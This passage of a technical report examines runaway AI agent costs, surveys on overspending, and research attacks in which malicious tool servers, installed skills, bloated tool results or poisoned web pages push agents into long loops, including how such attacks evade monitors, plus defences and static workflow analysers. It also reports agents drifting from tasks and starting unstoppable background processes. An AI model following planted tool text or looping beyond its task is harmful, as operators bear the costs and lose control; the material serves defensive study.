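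A runaway run may log no errors, so an alert that counts failed calls may not go off. The agent keeps reading the same files or repeating the same queries, sometimes after each compaction, while its output stays the same or changes only in wording. A more useful measure is the number of turns since the agent last found a new source or made a change that affected the result.

### Jobs that start themselves again

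A scheduled job can use a lot of resources even if every run has a strict limit, because each restart is a new run with a new allowance. In the simplest case, a timer starts the agent, which resumes its old conversation, adds to it and stops. The timer then starts it again, because nothing turns the timer off when the job is complete. An agent with a tool for setting up follow-up work can create the same cycle by scheduling its own next run each time.

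*Розробник втратив тисячі доларів, залишивши ШІ-помічника працювати на всю ніч*, a report from the Ukrainian news site 24tv.ua, retells a Reddit user's account of such a job. The user had set Claude Code to run every 30 minutes without a proper stopping condition. According to the report, Anthropic had shortened the tool's default cache lifetime from an hour to five minutes without announcing it. The cache therefore expired between runs, and each restart rewrote the 800,000-token conversation to it. The user reportedly received a $6,000 bill after one night.

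These figures are inconsistent. At the Claude Opus 5 price of $6.25 per million tokens for a five-minute cache write, each reload would cost $5, so 16 reloads in eight hours would cost $80. A $6,000 bill would require 1,200 reloads, or 25 days at that rate. Perhaps each restart involved many more calls, or the job ran for much longer than a night. The report also mentions thousands of requests a minute, which is hard to reconcile with a job that runs every half hour.

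In a log, a runaway scheduled job appears as a series of runs at regular intervals that each end normally. If the job resumes an old conversation, each run starts with a long prompt, and also with a large cache write if the cache has expired. If the agent schedules its own restarts, the intervals may be irregular, but each run can be traced to the one before it. The pattern is easy to miss when the operator looks at runs one by one, so the log needs to record which job or agent started each run.

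### Heavy use and faulty runs

Heavy use can exceed a budget without any run going wrong, so high spending alone is not evidence of a loop. Mint reports that Uber had spent its annual AI budget in four months by April, and that some technology companies had encouraged "tokenmaxxing", or using as many tokens as possible. Meta displayed its staff's consumption on a leaderboard and gave the top users titles such as "Token Legend". Ramp, a corporate-card provider, estimates that its clients' AI spending rose 13-fold in a year. The 1% of clients that spend the most per employee average about $7,450 per employee per month, compared with $11 for the median client.

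Press reports often describe both runaway runs and heavy intended use as AI costs out of control. In an interview with Fortune (2026), retold by Mint, the software executive Branden Jenkins described a weekend of coding with Claude that cost him $1,000. He attributed some of his spending to agents that drifted from the task, but he also said that users encourage a model to explore an idea before they realise where it is going, which means much of the work was intended. His account bought credit automatically in steps of $1,000, so a single charge could cover more tokens than he used that weekend.

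A fault can also cause an overrun without adding turns. In The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, the founder of an infrastructure company with about 700 staff says one person spent about $10,000 in a week because of a caching mistake. The company's heaviest users mostly spend no more than about $1,000 a week. In a log, a caching fault would appear as a normal number of turns with few or no tokens read from cache.

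To tell these cases apart, an operator can first break the bill down into the number of runs and the cost of each. If the number of runs has doubled and each costs the same as before, people are probably using the system more, unless a scheduled job started the extra runs. If a few runs account for most of the increase, the operator needs to check whether the later turns in those runs achieved anything, because some legitimate work produces logs that look like those of an accidental runaway.

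| Accident | Legitimate work with a similar log | How to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| Failed call repeated | Checking a slow job until it finishes | The checks return a valid status, not an error |
| Validator never accepts | Correcting a draft in stages | The objections change or become fewer |
| Agents return work to each other | Reviewing a document in rounds | Each round settles a point or adds information |
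| Finished work continues | Running the same tests after every edit | The code changes between tests |
| Job starts itself again | Monitoring a system indefinitely | Someone wants the job to continue and has budgeted for it |

The two problems also need different remedies. In a comparison of cost controls, Microsoft points out that sending easy tasks to cheaper models lowers the expected bill but doesn't bound the worst case. A cheaper model would have helped Uber's budget last longer, but Albergotti's agent could have kept looping at the lower price.

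Often nobody is in a position to make the distinction. TechRadar's *Cloud and AI bills looking a bit high?* quotes a researcher at Forcepoint, who says security teams rarely watch billing dashboards and finance teams rarely review prompts or agent designs. Forcepoint sells data-security products, but the observation fits the accidents above, in which only the log shows what caused the bill.

### What the surveys measure

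Cognizant (2026), an IT services company, published a survey in November 2026 in which 97% of organisations reported that an agent session had "escalate[d] beyond expected cost or activity". For 36%, runaway sessions had materially affected budget or operations. Only 32% had loop or retry breakers, which automatically stop an agent that is repeating itself, and these were the least common safeguard in the survey. For most of their workflows, 46% had defined when a person steps in.

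The respondents were 250 managers of technology spending in the United States, the United Kingdom and India, all directors or more senior at companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million. They answered online between 27 August and 5 September 2026. They can't represent smaller companies or individual developers, who account for several of the best-described accidents.

The wording makes the 97% figure much less informative than it sounds. A single session that cost slightly more than expected would count, and almost any company with many agents will have had one. The 36% figure, about 90 respondents, is more meaningful because it counts only material impacts, but each respondent had to decide what was material. The 32% figure doesn't show how many companies leave their agents without limits. A company that caps the number of turns may not regard the cap as a loop breaker, and a finance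 manager may not know what limits the engineers have set.

Cognizant also has a commercial interest in the results. The article, by the president of its Americas business, ends with a link to Cognizant AI Nexus, a product the company says makes AI costs "visible and predictable". The article reports that 72% of organisations had gone over budget on AI, but acknowledges that this doesn't prove runaway agents were responsible.

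Other vendors have surveyed people about bills rather than sessions, so their results mix runaway runs with heavy use. Harness (2026), which sells software for managing AI and cloud costs, surveyed 700 engineering leaders and practitioners in five countries. It found that 72% had experienced an unexpected AI cost spike or bill in the past year, but 57% of engineers said their organisation encouraged tokenmaxxing. Cisco's monitoring business Splunk surveyed 2,050 technical staff, and 60% said that unexpected spikes caused more operational strain than consistently high costs, according to IT-Online's *Avoid the hidden costs of AI agents* (2026).

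Only 20% of Harness's respondents said they could identify the reason within hours if their spending doubled overnight. The ledger agent in Churchill's account ran up its entire $50,000 bill within hours.

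## Anticipating attacks that inflate an agent's resource use

Anyone who can put text into an agent's context can try to cause runaway runs. The model's next step depends on the text in its context, so a tool result that looks like a routine request for one more check may be enough to keep a run going. Several research teams tested such attacks in 2026. They reported increases in resource use ranging from almost nothing to more than 14,000-fold, but they measured different things and ran their agents under very different limits.

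### Who controls the text and who pays

In the research assistant, several outsiders can contribute text to a run. The user writes the question. The author of a web page controls what a searcher reads when the search tool returns that page. Whoever runs the search service, or has broken into it, controls every search result and the tool's description, which the model reads at every turn. If the operator installs a third-party skill, a package of instructions and scripts that teaches an agent a procedure, the skill's publisher can write directly into the agent's instructions.

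The bill goes to whoever holds the account with the model provider, which is usually none of these people.

The attacker needs to control little more than the text of a tool or skill. *Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng et al., 2026) assumes an attacker who can edit only the text that a tool server presents, and who can neither alter the model nor see inside it. *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) assumes an attacker with no stolen credentials and no access to the victim's machine. The victim's agent must still use the tool or skill. *Clawdrain* (Dong, Lu et al., 2026) lists four ways to get a malicious skill installed: publishing it in a public registry, compromising a package it depends on, copying it into a local folder, or using injected instructions to make the agent write and install it.

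An attacker who steals an API key, a case TechRadar also describes, can bypass the agent and send requests straight to the model provider. Limits in the agent's code then have no effect, and only a spending cap on the key or account helps.

Researchers usually express the damage as an amplification factor, the resources used under attack divided by the resources used for the same task without the attack. A factor of 100 can mean a loss of a few cents or of hundreds of dollars, depending on what the task normally costs.

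### Longer reasoning in a single call

The simplest attacks lengthen one reply. A user can tell a reasoning model to re-examine every step, or an attacker can hide a difficult but irrelevant puzzle in the text of a web page. OverThink, an attack from 2025, uses such puzzles and is designed to leave the final answer correct.

Zhou and colleagues reproduced OverThink on six models, putting the puzzle in the user's request because their tasks involved no retrieved pages. Average output ranged from 87 to 1,298 tokens without the attack and from 369 to 13,053 with it. Each model call was capped at 16,384 output tokens, which is an effective bound against this attack. A reply that reached the cap would cost $0.82 at GPT-6 Astra's output price. But the cap applies to each call separately, so an attacker can get round it by causing more calls.

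### Tool calls that lead to more tool calls

The main attack in *Beyond Max Tokens* inflates an agent's resource use through a modified tool server. The server offers the same tool as before, under the same name, and eventually returns the correct result. Until then, its replies present the task as a procedure with several stages, each requiring another call with a long piece of filler text. If the model shortens the filler, the server rejects the call and requests a complete version. An automated search adjusts the wording to suit the tool and the model.

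Zhou and colleagues tested the attack on Qwen-3-32B, Llama-3.3-70B, a DeepSeek-trained version of Llama, Mistral Large, Seed-32B and GLM-4.5-Air. They used 464 requests from ToolBench and BFCL, two collections of tool-use tasks, and each request needed only one tool. Depending on the model, average output rose to between 57,255 and 90,298 tokens per request, which would cost about $2.90 to $4.50 at Astra's output price. This was 65.5 to 658 times the normal output. Mistral Large had the highest multiple even though it wrote the fewest tokens under attack, because it normally needed only 87.

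The cap of 16,384 tokens per call applied here too. Every reply was within that cap, but nothing limited the total. The attack had a budget of six tool calls, and six replies just below the cap add up to about 98,000 tokens.

The attack is hard to notice because the agent usually still gives a correct final answer. In 76% to 96% of requests, depending on the model and task set, the attack worked and the agent completed the task. The same models completed 84% to 100% of tasks with the unmodified tools, so an operator who checks only the answers would see at most a modest decline. The long replies go to the tool server rather than the user and look like part of the procedure, so the monitors the team tried flagged fewer than 3% of attacked runs.

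A fixed, hand-written version of the attack, which doesn't need the automated search, still produced between 32,853 and 71,032 tokens, although it worked less reliably. Limits on tokens or tool calls per session reduced the cost, but most attacks still succeeded within them and used up much of the allowance. Zhou and colleagues conclude that such limits throttle the attack without preventing it. Throttling may be enough for an operator whose main concern is the bill, provided the operator can afford to lose the full limit on every request.

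Loops can also form between tools that have nothing to do with the task. Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026) added 14 such tools to an agent's normal set in *Overthinking Loops in Agents*. Some return repeated text and a request for a further call. Others form a review process whose last stage sends the agent back to the start, and the rest add side tasks, such as listing possible applications. The tools' descriptions present these steps as mandatory. Each tool contains only trivial code, and each call finishes normally.

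Each of these tools returns its result to the model, which then requests the next tool. The execution graph therefore has no edges between the tools, and the loop runs through the ordinary cycle between the agent and its tools. A designer who caps the total turns of that cycle doesn't need to anticipate which tools an attacker might combine. Separate limits for each tool would be weaker, because an attack that used 14 tools could draw on 14 allowances.

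Lee and colleagues tested open-weight models in two settings. The simpler was a ReAct agent, which alternates between reasoning and tool calls, with 100 randomly chosen harmless tools. Six models worked on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and short programming problems, and token use rose by a factor of 1.04 to 14.59. The other setting was Qwen-Code, a coding assistant, working on seven problems that every model could solve without the added tools.

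| Model in Qwen-Code | Tokens per problem, normally | Tokens per problem, with the attack tools | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 31,600 | 343,900 | 10.9 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 45,900 | 6.5 million | 142.4 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 127,500 | 2.9 million | 22.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 273,500 | 1.5 million | 5.5 |
| GLM-4.6 | 334,300 | 33.8 million | 101.3 |

GLM-4.6 had a lower factor than MiniMax-M2 but used five times as many tokens under attack. Some runs produced no output because they continued until they exhausted their budget.

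Whether the ReAct agent still succeeded depended on the task. On the science questions, most models kept at least 90% of their normal accuracy while using 2.5 to 10.8 times as many tokens, so a monitor that tracked only accuracy would have missed the attack. DeepSeek-V3.2, however, fell from 70% to 27%. On the programming problems, three models dropped below 10%. But four of the six solved fewer than half of those problems even without the attack tools, which suggests that this agent already performed poorly on them and that a better-built one might lose less accuracy.

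The limits were loose, at 1,000 turns per session and a tool-call depth of 20 per turn. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026), a study of what agents do when tools fail, limited agents to 40 turns or rounds in two of its setups and to LangGraph's default of 25 steps in the third. A limit of 40 turns would have stopped the longest runs much earlier, so some of the largest factors may reflect the experiment's limits more than the strength of the attack. On two of the coding problems, MiniMax-M2 used about 8.1 million tokens and 3,000 seconds each, which looks like a common ceiling. The factors for these problems, 219 and 506, differ only because one problem normally took more than twice as many tokens as the other.

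Making the model less wordy didn't stop the loops. Lee and colleagues tried NoWait, which prevents a model from producing words that often introduce further reasoning, such as "wait" and "alternatively". NoWait can shorten each step, but these attacks add steps, so DeepSeek-V3.2 still used 15 times its normal number of tokens on the mathematics problems with NoWait on.

Reviewing tools one at a time has a similar weakness. *OverServe* (2026), which studies attacks that combine a malicious tool with a matching user prompt, includes an LLM reviewer that reads a tool's source code and approves it if the code follows its documentation and would terminate. A tool can meet both conditions and still contribute to a loop, because the sequence of calls can continue indefinitely even if each call terminates. A second reviewer screens the user's instructions for explicit requests to repeat a step, but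 an attacker can leave those requests out of the prompt if the tool's replies supply them.

### Instructions in installed skills

*Clawdrain* tests a staged procedure like the one in *Beyond Max Tokens*, but delivers it through a skill in OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that can run programs and edit files. OpenClaw adds the instructions of every enabled skill to every prompt, so even an unused skill adds tokens to each turn. When a request matches the malicious skill, its instructions describe a verification process of two to five stages, and an accompanying script does not return the answer until the agent has completed them all.

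Dong and colleagues ran the attack in a working OpenClaw installation with three commercially available models, using ordinary user queries as tasks. Costs use July 2026 list prices.

| Model | Cost of a normal request | Cost in the most demanding version | Increase in input tokens across versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $0.019 | $0.286 | 4.3 to 16.4 times |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | $0.008 | $0.023 | 2.7 to 2.9 times |
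| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $0.187 | $1.011 | 3.8 to 5.1 times |

These factors are far below those in *Beyond Max Tokens*, partly because the agents could run programs and wrote short scripts to generate the filler text instead of writing it out. Output never exceeded 5,333 tokens. The extra usage came mainly from input, since the agent reread its instructions, tool descriptions and history at every extra step. The factors are also lower because a normal OpenClaw request already reads between 13,000 and 61,000 tokens.

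The agents returned the expected answer in every configuration except the most demanding one. There, Claude Sonnet 4.6 filled its context window, summarised its history and still failed to produce the answer, at a cost of about $1. The operator still pays for a failure like this, although it is easier to notice than a slow run that succeeds.

The factors are approximate because the baseline is a normal request without the malicious skill, which may be for a different task. When Dong and colleagues compared one Gemini run with its matched normal run, they found a factor of 8.9, about half the 16.4 in their main results. According to Zhang and colleagues, an earlier version of *Clawdrain* reported a factor of six to seven.

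The OpenClaw installation used default settings, and the researchers monitored the spending themselves. They also turned off scheduled runs, which could cost the most. A skill that cost $0.286 per run would cost about $14 a day if it ran every half hour. A chat window may show the repeated tool calls, and a terminal may replace them with short progress messages, but a scheduled run may show the user nothing before the bill arrives.

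### Tool results that stay in the context

An attacker can also return a long but plausible result, which the operator then pays for again at every later turn. Zhang and colleagues call such content "persistent billable state". They tested six variants of the attack, including one that starts with small results and enlarges them later, one that spreads the loop across several tools, and one that adjusts its results to stay just below a suspected limit.

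*Persistent Billable State* reports a maximum ratio of 14,293 across 243 runs with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Mistral-Large, Llama-3.3-70B, Nemotron-120B and Qwen-3-235B. This ratio divides all the input in a run by the input of that run's first call, so it isn't an amplification factor in the usual sense. The runs began with a request of only two to ten tokens, and any long run has a high ratio by this measure. An ordinary 100-turn run that starts with 2,000 tokens and adds 1,500 per turn would have a ratio above 3,800 without any attack.

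The 69 attack sessions for which Zhang and colleagues had prices cost $0.82 on average and $3.40 at most. The nine normal sessions cost $0.014 on average and $0.025 at most. But when attacked and normal runs had to complete the same four turns and four tool calls, the attacked runs cost between 0.88 and 1.31 times as much as the normal ones, and all 40 sessions finished the workflow. Retained text alone therefore added little cost in a short run of fixed length. The large bills came from agents that continued for more turns while the results accumulated.

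Some models stopped on their own, but not reliably. Llama-3.3-70B ended all nine runs of the simplest attack within two turns. With a variant that changes the format of its results, the typical Llama run ended after its first call, but the worst one read more than 2,400 times its initial input. An operator who tested this variant a few times could easily conclude it was harmless. The main experiments measured cost, not whether the agent completed its task. The runs had turn and spending caps, but the surviving records don't include the maximum number of turns.

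### Defences that act before the next call

Zhang and colleagues put their defences in the program that runs the agent, so that the program can shorten or block each prompt before sending it.

One study tested three ways of handling earler tool results on two models: keeping them in full, deleting them, and replacing them with short summaries produced by ordinary code, without a model call. On tasks that didn't depend on the earlier results, keeping them in full cost 21% to 36% more than the alternatives. On 12 tasks that did, agents with summaries succeeded on 10 or 11, depending on the model, while agents whose earlier results were deleted succeeded on only two.

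Summaries shrink each prompt but don't limit the number of prompts, so the defence also includes four checks. The program stops the run if the prompt or the session contains too many tokens, if the prompt has grown abnormally since the last turn, if the agent has made too many tool calls, or if the run has cost too much. On the middle of three settings, the spending limit is $0.10 and the agent can take at most five tool turns in a row.

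When the researchers replayed 41 recorded attacks, the checks stopped every one at all three settings. The check for abnormal growth usually acted first, often at the second turn. A recorded attack can't adapt to a defence, so they also built seven sequences, most of them designed to stay below the growth threshold. The other checks stopped those, and the most expensive sequence reached $0.105.

Legitimate work was the harder test. The growth check misfired in only two of 1,050 normal runs, but the limit on consecutive tool turns interrupted all 60 legitimate workflows of 8 to 12 steps. The researchers then applied that limit only when the context was growing abnormally. This removed the interruptions, but seven workflows still exceeded the spending limit. The turn limit also no longer guarantees that a loop with small results will end, so the token and spending limits have to stop such loops.

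To help the workflows that ran out of money, Zhang and colleagues tied the spending limit to progress. A run starts with a limit of $0.10, which rises to $0.13 and then $0.16 as the program verifies that the run has reached certain milestones. The agent's own claims of progress don't raise the limit. With Mistral Small 4, 22 of 24 workflows finished under this policy, compared with 13 under a fixed limit of $0.10.

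The more successful policy also allowed 60% more spending, so the comparison doesn't show that the milestones made the difference. The fixed limit was close to what the tasks needed. Runs under it succeeded in four of 12 cases when they went first and in nine of 12 when they went second and could benefit from caching. A fixed limit of $0.16 might have done just as well, in which case the advantage of milestones would be that they stop an attacked run at $0.10 if it makes no progress. Milestones require a check that code can carry out, which is easier for a workflow with known steps than for an open research question.

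### Sources that keep supplying new topics

A poisoned source can also increase an agent's workload by giving it ever more items to investigate, which OWASP's 2026 list calls agent-tool fan-out. In September 2026 the security company Forcepoint published a simulation of this scenario with a research agent. According to SC Media, the agent made 500 tool calls at a simulated cost of $10 when it had no recursion limit or call budget. With a call budget, a depth limit and a circuit breaker that detects excessive fan-out, it made one call at a simulated cost of $0.02.

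The simulation shows how the attack works but doesn't measure how severe it is. The $10 cost of the uncontrolled run is the product of two numbers Forcepoint chose, a price of $0.02 per call and a cap of 500 calls, at which the run ended. The lookup tool was simulated, and Forcepoint knew of no real case of this attack. The run with controls only partly succeeded, since stopping after one lookup protected the budget but probably left the question unanswered.

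The scenario still deserves a designer's attention because the attacker may need only a web page. Forcepoint's example is a blog post with a long list of invented related articles. If every lookup returned five new topics and the agent followed them all, it would have made 781 lookups after four rounds of follow-ups, more than the simulation allowed. In the research assistant, such a page could lead the planner to start more searchers on the next pass, unless the code limits their number.

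### How far the laboratory figures carry over

The studies all show that text from a tool, skill or web page can lengthen an agent's run, but the amplification factors they report can't be used to predict what an attack would cost a particular operator.

| Study | What it counts | What it divides by | Factor | Limits in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Output tokens | Same requests, unmodified tool | 65.5 to 658 | 16,384 output tokens per call, six tool calls |
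| Lee and colleagues, Qwen-Code | All tokens | Same problems, no attack tools | 5.5 to 142.4 | 1,000 turns, tool-call depth of 20 per turn |
| Dong and colleagues | Input tokens | A normal request | 2.7 to 16.4 | OpenClaw's default settings |
| Zhang and colleagues | Input tokens | Input of the run's first call | Up to 14,293 | Turn and spending caps, turn limit not recorded |
| Forcepoint's simulation | Tool calls | A run with controls | 500 | 500 tool calls |

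*Clawdrain* is the closest to ordinary use, and its factors are the lowest of the five. *Beyond Max Tokens* used a simulator with prepared tool results and tasks that needed only one tool, so its agents had no obvious way to avoid writing the filler. Real systems are not always safer, though. Qwen-Code, a real coding assistant, was affected far more than the simple ReAct agent, perhaps because coding work gives an agent more steps at which a tool can redirect it.

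The models are another source of uncertainty. None of the four attack papers tested the strongest models of autumn 2026, and several of the models in *Persistent Billable State* were old by then. A more capable model may recognise a pointless procedure or write a script to complete it using few resources. It may also persist longer with a task that looks legitimate. In Zhang and colleagues' data, the families that took more turns generally had higher input ratios.

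Evidence from outside these experiments suggests that agents are vulnerable, but doesn't show how much an attack would increase their resource use. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) studied agents with access to email, the chat service Discord and a file system. The agents fell into conversations that kept consuming resources, and they responded to harmless requests by starting background processes with no condition for stopping. Zhang and colleagues cite AgentDoS, a study that found 36 vulnerabilities to resource exhaustion in 16 of 20 open-source agents. Their own scan of 3,830 public repositories for MCP servers and related software found visible resource safeguards in only 71. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because they argue that the safeguards belong in the program that calls the server.

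Attackers already have a way to deliver these attacks. Lee and colleagues point to malicious MCP packages that have appeared on npm, a public registry of JavaScript software. It is less certain that attackers will use them to inflate bills, since running up a stranger's costs earns nothing by itself, though a competitor or an extortionist might have a reason to do it.

The system's own limits are a better guide to how much an attack can inflate resource use than any published amplification factor. An attacker who controls the search results can push a run towards its worst-case bound but not beyond it. Under the limits set out earlier, an attack could raise the research assistant's model calls from the usual 22 to 906, about 41 times as many, and would probably increase token use by a larger factor.

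## Extracting the execution graph from an agent's code

Calculating a run's worst-case bound requires knowing which steps can follow which. Few projects keep this information in one place. Part of the execution graph is in the developer's code, part is in tool lists and configuration, and the framework adds the rest at runtime. Static analysis, which examines code or configuration without running it, can recover most of the graph. The designer has to assume the worst case wherever a model or the data decides the structure at runtime.

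### Finding the nodes and edges

The nodes are model calls, tools, agents and routers, but a framework's own list of nodes may be too coarse. In LangGraph, the developer decides how much work goes into a node. LangChain's *Graph API* documentation page advises that parsing, retrieval or a fixed chain of tools doesn't need its own node. A single node can therefore contain several tool calls, or an ordinary loop around a model call, and a drawing of the workflow would show it as one box. A designer can find what the drawing leaves out by searching the code for every call to a model provider or an external service.

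Declared edges are the easiest to extract. A LangGraph developer writes one line for each, naming the two nodes it connects. In Pydantic's graph library, the return type annotation on a node's run method determines its outgoing edges.

Conditional routes are harder to extract because an ordinary function chooses the next node. LangGraph can get the possible destinations from a list that the developer supplies or from the function's return annotation. Without either, according to LangChain's *add_conditional_edges*, the drawing treats every node as a possible destination. In the research assistant, an unannotated route out of the reviewer would appear to lead to the planner, the searcher, the reviewer itself and the end, even though the function only returns the planner or the end. An annotation removes the false edges. But Python doesn't enforce annotations, so one that omits a destination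 could hide a real edge unless the framework checks it. A LangGraph node can also choose the next node itself by returning a Command object, which Splunk's *Command and Send* describes as combining a state update with routing. Those routes don't appear among the graph's declared edges.

The framework adds other edges without any visible call. *AgentFlow* (Wang, Hou et al., 2026) gives an example written with OpenAI's Agents SDK. A research agent has a list of tools that contains a web search, and a list of handoffs (agents to which it can transfer control of the task) that contains an operations agent. The program's own code never calls the search function or the operations agent. The framework calls each one when the model's output requests it, so an analyser that follows only ordinary function calls would miss both edges. The paper's analyser, also called AgentFlow, recognises 143 such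 constructs in five frameworks, 61 of which affect control flow.

An agent used as a tool needs two edges, one to the agent and one back with its result. A handoff needs only the edge to the agent, and two agents that can hand work to each other form a cycle. Automatic retries need an edge from a step to itself. LangChain calls a LangGraph node a retry boundary, meaning that a retry can repeat every call inside the node, including those that succeeded the first time. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents IAL-Scan, a loop detector that also converts tool calls, handoffs, retries and agents used as tools into edges before it searches for cycles.

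If the research assistant runs on LangGraph and the searcher is a ready-made agent that receives the search tool in a list, the assistant's execution graph has eight edges.

| Edge | Where it comes from | What the code leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Start → planner | Declared | Nothing |
| Planner → searcher | Routing function that returns one item per sub-question | Width |
| Searcher → search tool | Tool list given to the searcher | Width within one turn |
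| Search tool → searcher | Framework, which returns the result | Number of turns |
| Search tool → search tool | Retry setting in the client library | Number of attempts, if the library has no maximum |
| Searcher → reviewer | Declared, waits for all searchers | Nothing |
| Reviewer → planner | Conditional route | Number of passes |
| Reviewer → end | Conditional route | Whether the reviewer ever accepts |

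The graph definition contains only five of these edges. The other three, all involving the search tool, create two of the assistant's three cycles.

Automatic extractors can also miss cycles, depending on how they classify edges. AgentFlow keeps control flow and data flow in separate graphs. It classifies an agent's call to a tool as control flow, but the tool's reply as only data flow. A search for cycles in the control-flow graph would therefore find agents that hand work back and forth but miss the loop between a search agent and its search tool. A designer has to combine the two graphs to find both kinds of cycle.

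Extractors also differ in how much they recover. On 60 sampled projects, AgentFlow found 639 control-flow edges. Agentic Radar, an open-source tool that works from the syntax of the code, found 352 but failed on 29 projects. Agent-Wiz, which works similarly, ran on all 60 and found 185. A higher count doesn't prove that a graph is more accurate, since AgentFlow deliberately includes routes that runs may never take. But the differences are large enough that a designer shouldn't assume one tool's output is complete.

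### Checking the shape of a workflow with Agentproof

*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that extracts workflows from LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) and checks them before deployment. A separate extractor for each framework reads the workflow object that the developer's code has built. LangGraph's compiled object already contains a graph. ADK nests agents inside sequential, parallel and loop containers, so its extractor converts this nesting into edges. The CrewAI extractor creates a node for each task and derives the edges from the tasks' order and dependencies. The AutoGen extractor records which agents can speak after each agent.

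The result is one graph format for all four frameworks. Each node has one of eight types: entry, exit, tool, LLM, router, human, subgraph or pass-through. Each edge is direct, conditional, parallel or a loop. Agentproof then runs six structural checks:

- The entry leads to every exit.
- Every node that a run can reach has some path to an exit.
- Every node except an exit has an outgoing edge.
- Every edge out of a router is conditional.
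- The workflow contains a human approval step, if the operator requires one.
- Every tool node names its tools.

When a path check fails, Agentproof prints a route through the graph that demonstrates the fault. In an email workflow, for instance, the developer had added a step that drafts replies to normal-priority messages but had forgotten to connect it to the step that sends replies. The printed route runs from the start to the drafting step, where the workflow gets stuck.

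Agentproof can also check the order of events. A developer might require a human review after each drafted email and before the next one, or require the workflow to anonymise personal data within three steps of fetching it. Agentproof turns each policy into a small state machine that tracks whether the workflow has met the requirement so far. It then explores every reachable combination of graph node and policy state. A 12-node graph with a two-state policy has at most 24 combinations, so the check is fast. The same state machines can monitor a live run and issue a warning, block a step or halt the run.

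Xavier and colleagues tested Agentproof on 18 workflows that they wrote themselves, based on common patterns and known mistakes. Five had structural defects, including a brainstorming workflow whose agents took turns forever with no path to the exit. Ten had no human approval step, although some of their tasks were arguably too low-risk to need one. The team also wrote 15 ordering policies and checked them against ten random simulated runs of each workflow. Static checking found the same violations as the simulated runs, plus one on a path those runs never took. The structural checks took about 105 milliseconds on an artificial graph of 5,000 nodes.

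Xavier and colleagues acknowledge that these rates don't show how often real workflows are faulty, because they planted the defects themselves. The evidence for the extractors is also thin. They recovered every node and edge in 27 test cases, but those cases used simplified stand-ins for framework objects, which are probably tidier than real projects.

Agentproof doesn't check loop limits or fan-out width. Its second structural check tests whether a cycle has an exit, and the research assistant's cycle passes because the reviewer can accept the findings. The assistant would pass every structural check except the one for human approval, even if its code let the reviewer reject the work forever. The graph format doesn't record width, so an edge from the planner to the searcher looks the same whether the planner starts four searchers or 4,000.

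The policies that allow a set number of steps come closest to a loop limit. For example, a developer could require a final answer within 50 steps of the first plan. The research assistant would fail a static check of this policy even if its code stopped the reviewer after two rejections, because the graph has no counters and contains a path that repeats the cycle indefinitely. During a live run, Agentproof can halt execution, so the same policy would cap the number of steps.

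### Adding shared state to the graph

In *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) record more about each workflow than its nodes and edges, because most of the faults they studied depend on how a step behaves, such as whether it waits for all its inputs. They collected 861 bug reports from 13 frameworks and identified 783 as faults in how developers had connected or configured a workflow. Only about a quarter of these faults were visible from the nodes and edges alone.

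Their analyser, APSIS, represents a workflow as steps, typed edges and channels. The edge types are data, control, conditional, tool, handoff and subflow. A subflow edge leads into a nested workflow. A channel is a named piece of shared state with a rule, called a reducer, for merging values that several steps write at once. Labels record details such as which inputs a step requires. The graph also records how the framework schedules steps, because the same edges can behave differently in different frameworks.

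If an agent counts consumption in shared state, the count depends on how the channel combines parallel writes. Suppose 20 parallel searchers each read a call counter of 40, add one and write back 41. If the channel keeps only the last value, the counter ends at 41 instead of 60, and a limit that depends on it takes effect too late.

APSIS supports LangGraph, AutoGen, Microsoft's Agent Framework, Haystack, Flowise and Langflow. It has 12 detectors in six groups, which look for:

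- workflows that stall or never end
- data of the wrong type passed between steps
- routes to missing or wrong destinations
- conflicting use of shared state
- nested workflows without their required inputs
- steps that exceed their role or ask for approval in the wrong order

Chen and colleagues tested APSIS on 135 faulty workflows and their corrected versions. It detected 84% of the faults and wrongly flagged 8% of the corrected versions, typically in under a second per workflow. The frameworks' own validators caught none of the faults. Three language models asked to review the same workflows found 77% to 88% of the faults but also flagged 49% to 67% of the corrected versions, so asking a model to read the code is a poor substitute. The test set included only faults that leave a trace in the graph, so APSIS would probably find a smaller share of all the faults that developers encounter.

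The team also applied APSIS to more than 40 active open-source projects and found 36 previously unknown faults in 21 repositories. Maintainers had fixed 33 and confirmed the other three. About half involved shared state. Some of the faults affect how many steps a run takes. In two projects, several branches led to a step that should have waited for all of them, but the developers had connected each branch separately, so the step ran more than once. If the research assistant's reviewer had this fault, it could reject the same pass twice and start the planner twice. The "waits for all searchers" entry in the edge list is therefore worth verifying in the code, because an arrow in a drawing doesn't show whether a step waits.

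It is less clear whether APSIS checks loop limits. Its runaway-loop detector reports a cycle that lacks an exit suited to the framework's scheduling. This is close to Agentproof's test, and the research assistant would pass it. Yet three of the 36 faults concern limits. One project had a step counter that the program never reached, another had a failure counter that kept resetting, and a third had a loop that ended only when the model set a flag. APSIS may therefore catch some missing or broken limits, but none of its published rules checks how large a limit is, and none of its 12 detectors checks fan-out width.

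The paper's main example shows why an exit doesn't guarantee that a cycle will end. Chen and colleagues represent a $47,000 runaway loop, apparently the one Kelly described, as a workflow in which a verifying agent always sends the work back to an analysing agent. APSIS detects this because the cycle has no exit. But Kelly says the pipeline worked correctly in testing, and a workflow without an exit could never have finished a test. If Kelly is right, the real workflow probably had an exit that the agents stopped taking, so a check for exits would have passed it.

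### Structure that only exists at run time

Extraction can't determine behavior that depends on a model's output or on data at run time. The safe rule for routes is to assume that a run can take any route the code permits. Chen and colleagues assume that a router can choose any of its known destinations, and they treat any edge they can't resolve as unsafe. IAL-Scan records an unresolved destination as a note on the node without adding an edge. That suits a tool meant to report few false alarms, but a designer who needs a bound should add the edge.

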